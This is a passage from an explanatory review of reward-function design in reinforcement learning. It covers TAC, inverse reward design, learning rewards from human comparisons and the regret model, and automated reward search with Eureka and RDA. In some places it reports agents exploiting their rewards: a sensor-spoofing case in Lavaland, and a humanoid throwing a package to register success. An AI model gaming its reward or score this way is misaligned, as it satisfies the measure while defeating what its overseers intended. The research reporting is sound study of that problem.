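The participants who saw the score also reported about 30 per cent less mental workload. The difference in success was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042 on a one-sided test), and the groups were so small that one more working reward among the first group's five would have doubled that group's average to about 0.4. The score saved little labour, since participants adjusted their weights an average of 44 times with it and 50 times without it.

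The individual results also show that a higher TAC doesn't guarantee a better agent. Two participants wrote very similar rewards. Both gave 10 for a safe landing, −10 for a crash, and the same amounts for approaching the pad and for putting a leg down. One reward also subtracted 0.1 for each engine on every step it fired, and penalized tilting ten times as heavily as the other. This reward had the higher TAC, 0.68 against 0.62, but its agents never landed on the pad, while the other reward's agents always did. A plausible reason is that small penalties add up. Firing both engines for 100 steps would subtract 20 points, twice what a safe landing adds.

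Another participant gave a safe landing 1,000 points and set the other seven weights to zero. This reward's TAC was 0.73, among the best in the study, but the agents landed on the pad only 17 per cent of the time. TAC measures only how well a reward ranks finished runs, and a sparse reward can rank them well while giving an untrained agent almost nothing to learn from.

The expert, one of the paper's authors, labelled 148 pairs of clips, and the researchers drew the 15 from these. Some of the labels are debatable. When both landers failed, for example, the author preferred one that crashed quickly, which saves fuel, to one that hovered before crashing. The participants had to match these preferences, whether or not they shared them.

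The paper also introduces Soft-TAC, a smoothed version of the score that a program can maximise directly to fit the weights to the preferences without manual adjustment. In Lunar Lander, rewards fitted this way did about as well as those of the participants who saw the score. In a racing game, they produced aggressive or timid drivers depending on the labels.

### From objectives to terms to weights

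TAC starts from a reward whose terms have already been chosen. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) sets out a procedure that starts earlier, with a description of the task in ordinary language. Shi and Knox intend it for people who aren't experts in reinforcement learning.

To find the objectives, the designer first lists everything the system should do and asks why each item matters, until there is no more basic reason to give. "Avoid tolls" and "take fuel-efficient routes" are both ways of saving money, and "avoid construction" is a way of saving time. The designer then looks for something measurable to stand for each basic objective, such as the length of the trip in seconds or its cost in dollars. Asking why is a good defence against shaping by accident, because a designer who asks why the car should stay in the centre of its lane will probably conclude that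 the reason is safety, and can then reward safety instead.

The second step is to choose the reward's terms from this list of measurements, which may be long, expensive and repetitive. Shi and Knox draw a diagram with an arrow from each measurement to the others it affects. A measurement is covered if the designer includes it in the reward, or if all its direct causes are covered. An algorithm then finds the cheapest selection that covers everything the designer cares about. Suppose hard braking is the only cause of both passenger discomfort and brake wear. If braking costs 1 to measure, discomfort costs 5 and brake wear costs 3, the algorithm will choose to measure braking alone.

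This step can undo the first, in which the designer worked back from means to ends, because the algorithm may replace an end with a cause of it that is easier to obtain. A penalty for hard braking, for example, is a hint about how to drive, and it applies even when the car brakes to avoid a pedestrian. Also, even when a set of measurements covers another measurement, a weighted sum of them may not reproduce it. A trip's time is its distance divided by its average speed, so those two measurements cover it, but no weighted sum of them ranks all trips by time.

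The third step sets the weights by asking someone to choose between imaginary outcomes. Suppose only time and money matter, and let w be the value of saving a minute and 1 − w the value of saving a dollar. The first question might be whether you would pay $5 to save five minutes. If you say yes, w is above 0.5. The next question is whether you would pay $15 for the same five minutes, and if you say no, w is below 0.75. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. With more terms, each answer cuts a region of possible weights instead of a line, and the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of terms.

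The program never asks a question that earlier answers have settled, so the answers can never contradict one another. Shi and Knox count this as a strength, but it also means that the program can't detect a mistaken answer. If you misread the first question and say no, the program discards every value above 0.5, including the right one, and no later question lets you recover it. People do misread questions and change their minds, so a practical version would need to repeat some questions.

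The result is a weighted sum, which Shi and Knox defend as easy to interpret and compute with. One objection is that some compromises never score highest under any weights. Shi and Knox also report no experiments, so they haven't shown whether non-experts can follow the procedure.

### Setting a reward without running the system

Trial and error is slow, and for some tasks it is unacceptable. A public health agency can't impose a dozen lockdowns to see which one people prefer, and a doctor can't test bad insulin doses on patients. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, propose a method called EARS for such cases.

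It begins with a conversation between two language models. One plays one or more stakeholders, and the other plays a facilitator who draws out what the stakeholders care about. The models work from a description of the task and of what the system can observe. They agree on a few measurable features and write each as a short Python function. For a pandemic, these features might be the share of people in critical condition, the strictness of the rules and hospital capacity. The models also guess the range of values each feature could take.

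A program then generates outcomes by picking random values within those ranges, and asks which of two outcomes is better. One might have few critical cases and a long, strict lockdown, and the other more cases and looser rules. The program looks for pairs whose ranking varies most among the weights that fit the earlier answers. The outcomes in each pair differ in at most two features, which makes them easier to compare. Many of the outcomes couldn't happen in reality, but the answers still provide information about the weights.

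Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on lockdown rules, insulin doses and motorway driving, using TAC to measure how closely each reward matched a known target reward. EARS came closer to the target than asking a language model to write the whole reward, and it did at least as well as methods that gathered preferences about real runs. Giving the language model an extremely detailed description of the target often brought its reward no closer.

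The result is still readable code, with a weight on each named feature. But a language model played the stakeholder, and the preferences came either from the known reward or from a language model that had read a written statement of the goals. The experiments therefore test whether the method can recover preferences that were already specified. They don't show that a patient with diabetes would recognise the features as the ones that matter to her, or could give sensible answers about made-up outcomes. TAC, by contrast, has had two small tests with working practitioners.

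### Treating the reward as evidence

Better tools won't help with a situation the designer never thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who is building a robot to fetch things overland. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she rewards the robot for reaching its target quickly and for keeping off the grass. Then the robot comes across lava. Alice didn't account for lava when she wrote the reward, so a robot that follows the reward literally may drive straight in.

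Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants, and should interpret it in the light of the environment she had in mind when she wrote it. They assume that she chose a reward that leads to good behaviour there. The robot can then work backwards from the reward she wrote to the true rewards that would have made it a good choice:

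P(w | w̃, M) ∝ [exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)] × P(w)

The left side is the probability that w is the true set of weights, given that Alice wrote the weights w̃ for the training environment M. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the robot calculates the right side for every candidate w and then scales the results to add up to 1. The terms on the right are:

- **φ̃** lists how much of each feature the robot collects, on average, when it follows Alice's reward in training. Here the features are the numbers of cells of dirt, grass and lava that it crosses.
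- **w·φ̃** multiplies those amounts by the candidate weights and adds them up. It is the true return of the robot's training behaviour if w is what Alice really wants.
- **β** is how good a designer the robot takes Alice to be. If β is 0, her reward tells the robot nothing, and a high β means that she almost certainly picked one of the best rewards available.
- **Z(w)** adds up the same exponential for all the rewards that Alice could have written. Dividing by it means that a candidate gains nothing by giving a high return to every kind of behaviour.
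- **P(w)** is the prior, or how likely the candidate seemed before the robot saw Alice's reward.

Here is a small example with invented numbers. In training, the robot can reach its target by a path of 10 dirt cells or a shortcut of 4 grass cells. Alice writes a reward that sends it along the dirt, and the only other reward she could have written would send it over the grass. Take β as 0.5 and three candidates that seemed equally likely at first:

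| Candidate true reward for each cell | Return on dirt path | Return on grass | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt −1, grass −5, lava −1 | −10 | −20 | 49% |
| Dirt −1, grass −5, lava −100 | −10 | −20 | 49% |
| Dirt −1, grass −1, lava −1 | −10 | −4 | 2% |

The third candidate is unlikely because Alice would have made a poor choice if she didn't mind grass. The first two differ only in the weight on lava. There was no lava in training, so they explain her choice equally well, and the robot can't tell which is right.

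Suppose the robot has to choose between a direct route across 4 cells of dirt and 1 of lava, and a detour over 12 cells of dirt. The direct route earns −5 under the first and third candidates but −104 under the second. The detour earns −12 under all three. A cautious planner compares each route's worst case and takes the detour, although Alice never mentioned lava.

Averaging over the possible weights would also have chosen the detour here, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to planning with the mean weights, and so ignores how uncertain the weights are. Planning cautiously for the worst case is also complicated, because the worst case depends on what the planner compares each route with. In their tests, comparing it with typical behaviour from training worked best.

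### How the method did in Lavaland

The experiments used a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted how many runs entered the lava.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for lava that was always zero in training. A second version imitated reward hacking. The robot had two sensors that agreed throughout training, but on the test maps one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that relies on the second sensor will head for the lava to collect the reward. With inverse reward design and cautious planning, the robot mostly avoided the lava in both versions and, in the second, went to the target that both sensors recognised.

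A harder version gave the robot 50 raw measurements for each cell and no feature for lava. The robot still entered the lava less often than one that maximized its reward as written. The method did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and then set the reward on the labels. Such a classifier has to give lava one of those three labels, and will sometimes label it as target.

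Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either set the training reward themselves or picked it at random, and left studies with human designers for later. Their method also requires the robot to work out its best route under many candidate rewards, which is feasible on their small grids but would take far longer in a realistic task.

### Designing for one environment at a time

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, used the same formula to make the designer's job easier. A designer usually wants one reward that works in several test environments, and a change that corrects the behaviour in one often spoils it in another. P23's Hungry Thirsty reward, for example, was valid in some layouts but not in others. Ratner and colleagues let the designer write a separate reward for each environment. A program treats each one as evidence about the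 same true reward, and multiplies the terms:

P(w | all the rewards) ∝ P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) × P(w̃₂ | w, M₂) × … × P(w)

Each term is the probability that a designer who wants w would write that reward for that environment. A set of weights keeps a high probability only if it explains the designer's choices in all the environments. The robot then plans with the average of the likely weights.

Two studies with participants recruited online compared setting one reward for all the environments with setting a separate reward for each. Every participant used both methods. In one study, 30 people adjusted sliders to set rewards for a grid world with five maps. In the other, 60 people set four weights for a robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person, keeping suitable distances from the vase and from the person's head and torso.

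Separate rewards took 51.4 per cent less time to design than single rewards, on average across the two studies, and reduced regret by 69.8 per cent. Regret is the true reward the robot loses compared with the best it could have done, and Ratner and colleagues measured it in environments the participants hadn't seen. Participants also rated the separate method as much easier. Some of the improvement might have come from the inference rather than from writing the rewards separately, so the researchers applied the same inference to the single rewards. This improved the single rewards in the grid world, but separate rewards still did significantly better in both studies.

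The size of the benefit depends on the problem. In follow-up experiments with a wider range of grid worlds, using separate rewards reduced time by an average of 25.7 per cent and regret by an average of 43.6 per cent. It helped most when each map contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. It helped less when maps had all five, because the designer had to balance everything at once anyway, or only two, because either method was easy. With three, seven or nine maps instead of five, the saving in time was not statistically significant, though the rewards were still better.

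This is the best evidence from human participants for any of these corrections, but the participants had help that real designers don't get. Ratner and colleagues showed them the path the robot should take, so they only had to find weights that produced it. Real designers often have to decide what good behaviour is while they are tuning the reward. The participants could also see the effect of a change by simulating the robot's path, without training a policy.

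### What the robot has to assume

Inverse reward design assumes that the designer chose a reward that works well in the training environment. The Hungry Thirsty experiments give reason to doubt that assumption. P25 wrote a reward whose best policy is to drink forever. A robot using inverse reward design would treat endless drinking as evidence of what P25 wanted, and its confidence in that inference would increase with the skill it assumed P25 had.

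A low β makes the robot less certain, but it represents designers' mistakes as random, when designers tend to make the same ones, such as scoring states one at a time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the designer's errors is simple and suggest including systematic biases in future versions. Somebody would first have to identify those biases, which researchers in the field Byrnes proposes could do.

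The robot also needs a list of candidate rewards, and it can't infer one that isn't on the list. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot in Lavaland that sees each cell only as amounts of red, green and blue. Probably no weighted sum of those three numbers would represent what Alice wants.

Inverse reward design can also make a robot too cautious. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid lava, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that it will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. This could be a serious problem in driving. Suppose that the roundabout reward, with its penalty of 10 for a collision, produces a car that never crashes in the simulator. A true penalty of 1,000 or 100,000 would explain the designers' choice at least as well as 10. Inverse reward design would therefore treat the penalty as uncertain, which is useful because the audit found 10 to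 be too small. But a planner that assumed the largest of these penalties would reject any trip with a real chance of a collision, so the car would never drive anywhere.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will have to ask the designer about such cases. That seems sensible, since an engineer who had never considered lava could answer a question about it in a second. But the engineer's answer to how many kilometres the car should drive per collision would be only one person's opinion.

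### Correcting errors for one person

All these methods aim to match the preferences of whoever supplies them. In inverse reward design, the "true" reward is the one the designer has in mind. Even if the method worked perfectly, the can-collecting robot would value the colleague's time as its designer does. The Lunar Lander study has the same limit, since participants with better scores had come closer to one author's view of a good landing, including the view that a doomed lander should crash quickly.

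People other than the designer can also give the preferences. A cyclist or a passenger who can't write a reward function could still watch pairs of drives and say which they prefer. A team could then calculate a separate TAC for each group. If a reward scored 0.9 with passengers and 0.3 with cyclists, the team would know before training that it had a disagreement to settle, and could see which drives caused it. Muslimani and colleagues plan to study cases with several experts, and the Lunar Lander paper also leaves conflicting preferences to future work. Neither offers a rule for deciding how much the cyclists' score should count.

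## The case for learning the reward from people

A cyclist who compares pairs of drives can help a team check a reward that an engineer wrote. A program could also fit a reward directly to her choices, so nobody has to write one. The main argument for this is that people can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can write a formula for it.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles eggs. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and it isn't clear how to write that function. But anyone who cooks could watch two attempts and say which was going better. Writing the reward is especially hard when the sensor is a camera, because the engineer has to score progress from raw images. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) gives this difficulty as a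 reason to learn the reward.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues base the research programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* on two assumptions. The first is that a program can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. They find this plausible because most people manage to learn each other's intentions, and because programs have learned other concepts that are hard to define, such as the difference between pictures of cats and dogs. The second is that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. For example, a spectator who can't do a backflip can still tell a good one from a bad one. They accept that some tasks are exceptions, such as answering a yes-or-no question, where checking the answer may be as hard as giving it.

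Learning the reward from people would also spare them the kind of calculation that the Hungry Thirsty experts got wrong. Someone who only had to judge behaviour could have immediately rejected a creature that stood at the water and never ate.

Many people could therefore contribute to a decision that one engineer used to make, and paying them can be inexpensive. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the American minimum wage. But a company could still ask only its own engineers. Leike and colleagues deliberately leave open whose preferences an agent should follow and how to combine them.

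### Learning from demonstrations

One way to learn a reward is to watch someone do the task well and work out what reward would explain their behaviour. This is called inverse reinforcement learning because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and finds the behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three algorithms for it and said the main difficulty is that many rewards fit the same behaviour.

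Suppose a commuter always pays a $3 toll to save ten minutes over the free road. A program that watches her can infer that she values a minute at more than 30 cents, but 31 cents a minute and $50 a minute explain her choice equally well. If the toll rose to $5, a car that had learned the 31-cent value would switch to the free road, and one that had learned the $50 value would keep paying.

Some rewards that fit a person's behavior are useless. *Inverse Optimization* (2021) notes that if every action earns zero, every policy is optimal, including that person's. Adding potential-based shaping to any reward that fits gives another that fits, so there are infinitely many candidates.

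Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the all-zero reward, but in the commuter's case it would favour the highest value of a minute that the program allows, even though nothing in her behaviour supports that choice.

A later method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that people usually choose well but sometimes don't. Under its rule, the probability of each course of action is proportional to exp(return) (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). If the commuter takes the toll road nine days in ten, the toll road's return must be higher than the free road's by ln 9, about 2.2. The all-zero reward no longer fits, because it predicts that the commuter takes the toll road five days in ten.

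This still doesn't determine what a minute is worth to her. If a is the weight on a minute and b is the weight on a dollar, the program can infer only that 10a − 3b = 2.2. Both a = 0.52, b = 1 and a = 0.25, b = 0.1 satisfy this equation, but a minute is worth 52 cents under the first pair and $2.50 under the second. The program would need data on how she responds to other tolls.

Demonstrations also require someone who can do the task. Christiano and colleagues point out that a person may be unable to demonstrate a movement for a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's.

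### Learning from comparisons

People can compare two attempts at a task that they couldn't do themselves. The method of Christiano and colleagues works like this:

1. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, and the program takes clips of one or two seconds from its behaviour.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or says that they can't compare them. The program discards the pair in the last case.
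3. The program fits a reward function, in the form of a neural network, to all the choices so far.
4. The agent trains on this learned reward.
5. The program picks new pairs of clips from the agent's latest behaviour, and the person compares those too.

The fitting, the training and the comparisons all happen at the same time. This approach, a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, later became a standard way to train language models.

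To fit the reward in step 3, the program needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let R₁ and R₂ be the predicted returns of the two clips, meaning the sums of the rewards that the network gives to the steps in each. Then

P(person prefers the first) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

If the predicted returns are 2 and 1, this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73 per cent. Only the difference matters, so returns of 102 and 101 also give 73 per cent. A difference of 3 gives 95 per cent. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how likely one is to beat the other.

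The program then calculates a penalty for each pair, −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the person's choice. If the person picks the first clip in the example, the penalty is −ln 0.73 = 0.31, and if they pick the second, it is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. The program adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty, which tends to raise the predicted reward for whatever the preferred clips have in common.

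Christiano and colleagues made some practical changes to this. They assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which lowers the 73 per cent to 71. They also trained several networks and asked people about the pairs on which the networks' predictions disagreed most, though in some tasks this worked less well than picking pairs at random.

Step 5 was important. When the program collected all its comparisons at the start of training, agents playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and rallies went on indefinitely.

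### Learned rewards against written ones

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, all of which already had written rewards. They hid these rewards from the agents that used the method and trained other agents on them for comparison. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and then compared clips, taking three to five seconds per pair.

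With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as those trained on the written rewards. The games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons each. In Qbert, the agent trained on people's choices never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, people favoured any progress towards overtaking other cars, and the agent trained on their choices did better than one trained on the game's score with a similar algorithm. However, a different algorithm that used only the score did about as well as the agent trained on people's choices.

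All these tests measured success by the total written reward, which the benchmarks' designers had defined. The results show that non-experts can convey a known goal by comparing clips, but they can't show that people convey it better than a designer's formula does, because the formula was the standard. The results from human feedback are also less certain than the others, since each comes from a single training run, and one of the researchers supplied the feedback for two of the eight robotics tasks.

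An agent trained on a learned reward can score higher on the written reward than one trained on the written reward directly. When a program answered the robotics comparisons according to the written reward, training on a reward learned from 1,400 answers produced slightly better robots than training on the written reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gave more useful feedback during training. The thirsty creature also reached its highest fitness with a reward that differed from fitness.

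The backflip came closer to a real test, because the task had no reward to begin with. The researchers taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do repeated backflips by answering about 900 comparisons in less than an hour. They also wrote a reward for the same trick, which took them two hours. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the research, gives the code, which amounts to

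reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × vel_act + 0.05 × backslide)

Here backroll is how fast the robot spins backwards. The other terms add reward for height, effort at the joints and moving backwards. Both rewards produced backflips, but OpenAI calls the one from the hand-written reward "a lot less elegant". The formula has no term for landing upright, but a person comparing clips can favour upright landings without having thought of them beforehand.

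This example illustrates the argument well but is weak evidence for it. It covers only one trick, and the researchers promoting the method answered the comparisons, wrote the rival reward and judged the results without a score. The hour of feedback also doesn't include the work of building the learning system, although that system can be reused for other tasks.

A fairer test would use judges who didn't know which reward had trained which robot. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to evaluate robots, describes RoboArena, a project in which people compare two finished policies without knowing which is which. The project combines their choices into a ranking, so nobody has to write a formula for success.

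Recent comparisons have other limits. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two policies for reaching a goal among obstacles, one trained on a written reward alone and the other on the same reward plus 0.2 times a reward learned from people. Each policy made 30 runs with matching starts, goals and obstacles. The second reached the goal more often and by shorter paths on average, and in the example shown it kept further from the obstacles. This is evidence for adding a learned reward to a written one, not for replacing the written one. The researchers chose the measures, one of which was the combined reward, and this measure favours the policy trained on it.

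The Lunar Lander study's comparison of Soft-TAC with hand-set rewards relied on one author's preferences. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most robotics research on learning from human preferences uses a written reward instead of people to answer the comparisons, because people cost too much. Such experiments are useful for testing algorithms, but good results don't show that people could have supplied the answers, or that their answers would have led to better behaviour.

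Real answers are also harder to learn from. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* describes choices between two clips as "ambiguous and noisy". A person may prefer one clip because the robot was quick and another because it was gentle, but the program receives only the choices. The paper proposes letting people express preferences more freely.

### What people judge when they compare clips

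Christiano and colleagues assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that people instead judge a clip by its regret, the return the agent gives up by not taking the best actions available.

Suppose an agent is five steps from a goal and every step costs 1. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and the other shows two steps away. The rewards in each clip add up to −2, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will be evenly split, though nearly everyone would surely pick the first. Let V be the best return the agent can get from a given position onwards. In a task without chance,

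regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)]

Two steps towards the goal: −5 − [−2 + (−3)] = 0

Two steps away: −5 − [−2 + (−7)] = 4

If the formula uses negative regret instead of the return, the probability of preferring the first clip is 1 / (1 + exp(−4)), or 98 per cent.

A program that learns a reward from people's preferences can learn the wrong one if it makes the wrong assumption about how people choose. Knox and colleagues describe one clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't hit yet, and another of a car that escapes a crash with only a scrape. Most people would prefer the second. A program that assumes people choose by adding up the rewards in each clip has to give the second clip the higher total, and so may learn that scraping a wall is better than driving normally.

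Even if people did judge clips by summed reward, their choices would leave out information that the agent needs. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the formula's predictions don't change. Comparing such clips therefore can't establish whether a step should earn −1 or +1. At −1, the best policy is to reach the goal quickly, and at +1 it is never to reach it. Knox and colleagues ran into this problem in their experiments, where the usual method performed catastrophically on tasks that end at a goal unless they added a workaround. Making every run the same length avoids the problem. Christiano and colleagues had done that for a different reason, to stop the end of a run from giving the agent clues about the task.

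Comparisons of outcomes may also fail to show how much risk people accept. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10, and declining it earns 0. People who always prefer the better outcome will prefer winning to declining and declining to losing, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. But the gamble loses 0.5 on average in the first case and gains 0.5 in the second. Similarly, knowing that people prefer arriving to staying parked, and staying parked to crashing, isn't enough to work out what chance of a crash they would accept. A learned driving reward could therefore have the same fault the audit found in hand-written ones.

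Some inconsistency in people's choices would help here, because people are more likely to mix up outcomes that are close in value. Judging by regret avoids the difficulty, because people then compare the decision to gamble with the decision to decline. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons made by regret always lead to a reward whose best policies are the right ones.

### Evidence for the regret model

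To find out how people really choose, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a game about a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. The van lost $1 or $2 for each move, depending on the road surface, gained $50 at its destination and lost $50 if it hit a sheep. The grid also had coins and roadblocks. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

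| Assumption | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| People choose at random | 0.69 |
| People compare summed rewards | 0.62 |
| People compare regret | 0.57 |

The penalty is again −ln(p), so lower is better. A penalty of 0.57 corresponds to giving each actual choice a probability of about 57 per cent, and 0.62 to about 54 per cent. The regret model therefore predicted individual choices better, but neither model predicted them well.

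The regret model led to near-optimal driving more often when the sets held roughly 18 to 90 choices. With 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. The researchers had collected some of the choices to help the summed-reward model, and without those it did worse than a van moving at random. As in the earlier tests, they wrote the reward that defined success, and they also taught it to the participants. The study therefore measures how well a program can recover a known reward, and the participants' own values played no part.

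The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is less likely when they don't know the task well. It also requires the program to estimate the best possible return under each reward the program considers. Knox and colleagues used an approximation to make this practical.

Other researchers have proposed less demanding models. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards plus the reward they expect to follow from where it ends, and those expectations may be wrong. *SP3O* (2026) uses a model between summed reward and regret. It assumes that people understand what the agent's current policy will lead to, but not that they know the best policy.

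Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried changing how people choose instead of changing the model. They used the delivery game again. Their team overlaps with the one that proposed the regret model, so their results aren't independent confirmation of it. Training people to compare either summed reward or regret, with ten people in each group, made their choices fit the corresponding model better. When the researchers trained people on one game and tested them on another, only the training in summed reward had a clear effect. But the choices of people with no such training fitted the regret model better than the choices of those trained in summed reward fitted the summed-reward model.

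Choices that fit the formula more closely didn't always produce a better reward. In the original game, choices from people trained to compare summed rewards led to good driving less often than choices from the untrained group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that choices based on summed rewards leave out.

The wording of the question also affected people's choices, though these groups had only nine or ten people each. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices towards summed reward. In a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about where each path led. The only significant change was towards regret, which is based on the decision to enter a tunnel, regardless of where the van comes out.

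## The case for letting a program search for the reward

The experts in the Hungry Thirsty study each tried about four rewards in an hour. A program can run the same loop of writing, training and revising on dozens of rewards in a day. It can also test very different rewards side by side, and no designer has to give up a favourite after spending hours writing it.

People who favour automated search mostly agree with the criticism of hand-tuning and conclude that computers should do more of the tuning. In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) bases this conclusion on Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that building human ideas into AI systems doesn't work in the long run. Mathewson wants researchers to stop writing reward functions by hand.

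Automated search for rewards is older than today's language models. Singh and colleagues found the best reward for their thirsty creature by testing all 3,240 candidates. In 2010 Niekum, Barto and Spector evolved small reward programs, and in 2019 the AutoRL system tuned reward terms that people had supplied. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, searching freely over programs took many training runs, while the more efficient methods needed either a person to set the form of the reward or access to the agent's planning process.

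### How Eureka works

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had a language model, GPT-4, write the candidates. This was a turning point because GPT-4 could write a plausible reward in ordinary code from a description of the task, without a template. The search works like this:

1. The program gives GPT-4 the task description and the part of the simulator's code that lists what it can measure, such as the positions of a robot's fingertips. It leaves out any existing reward.
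2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions.
3. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each one that runs, and a fixed task score rates the policies.
4. The program keeps the reward that led to the best policy, and summarises how the score and each term of the reward changed during training.
5. GPT-4 receives that reward and the summary, and writes 16 new versions.

A search lasts five rounds. Ma and colleagues ran five searches for each task, so they could test up to 400 rewards.

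The summary in step 4 helps GPT-4 identify which term is causing the problem, something human designers often have to guess. Its instructions are to rewrite the whole reward if success stays near zero, rescale any term that is much larger than the others, and change or drop any term that hardly moves. When GPT-4 received only the task score, the average result on nine tasks fell by 28.6 per cent.

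The product is readable code. For a robot hand that turns an object to a target angle, one revised reward was

reward = 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × closeness − 0.2 × spin penalty

where closeness depends on the distance from the fingertips to the object, and the penalty applies when the object spins too fast.

### Eureka against the experts

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Each task came with a dense reward written by the researchers who had designed the task. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed these experts on 83 per cent of the tasks, but that figure appears to count ties as wins. Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks in one set and on 15 of 20 in the other, which makes 24 of 29, or 83 per cent.

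They also report an average improvement of 52 per cent, which comes from comparing three policies on the task score:

normalised score = (Eureka − sparse) / |expert − sparse|

Here "sparse" is the score of a policy trained directly on the task score. If the sparse policy scores 2, the expert's 6 and Eureka's 8, the result is (8 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 1.5, a 50 per cent improvement over the expert's. The researchers limited each task's result to between 0 and 3 before averaging, because Eureka's margin was very large on a few tasks.

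The comparison was unfair to Eureka in one respect, since the training settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards. But Eureka also had an advantage, because it chose its rewards using the same score later used to evaluate them. The results don't show what the experts could have done with 400 attempts and that score to guide them. Ma and colleagues did retrain on each final reward five times, which guards against a reward winning because of one lucky run.

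Automated search can also overfit a reward, in Booth and colleagues' sense of the term. Eureka tested every candidate reward for a task with the same algorithm and settings, and used them again in the final comparison. A reward that won this way might do badly with another algorithm.

Ma and colleagues also tried starting the search from an expert's reward. On every task they chose for this test, the resulting reward beat both the expert's and the one Eureka had written from scratch. The researchers suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less good at turning them into a reward. The Hungry Thirsty experts, for example, knew that food and water mattered but got the numbers wrong.

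### Asking a model to judge the behaviour

Eureka's task score often records only whether the robot reached the goal. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) give an example of the problem in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*. The task required a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while staying in contact with it. Eureka found a reward that taught the humanoid to throw the package to the target, which counted as success.

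Their own system, RDA, replaces the score with a vision-language model, a language model that can also process images. The model splits the instruction into subtasks, rates videos of each trained policy on every subtask from 0 to 1, and describes what went wrong. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average rating and prompts the model to revise it.

In one round of the package task, the humanoid leaned on the box with its torso. The model rated it 0.5 for placing both hands on the box, and then changed the reward for moving the box to

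forward reward = forward movement × min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

If either hand is off the box, the smaller contact value is zero, so moving the box earns nothing from this term.

Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka and with the dense rewards supplied with the tasks:

| Tasks | Source of reward | Followed the instruction | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks | RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 |
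| | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| | Experts | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | RDA | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| | Eureka | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| | Experts | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The figures for following the instruction favour RDA. They are GPT-4.1's ratings of videos of the policies, and RDA had selected its rewards by a similar method using GPT-5. The experts' rewards also scored low on the humanoid tasks partly because Lee and colleagues wrote those instructions after the experts had written the rewards. Still, pushing a package is visibly different from throwing it, and Eureka's score didn't distinguish them.

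### Six methods under the same conditions

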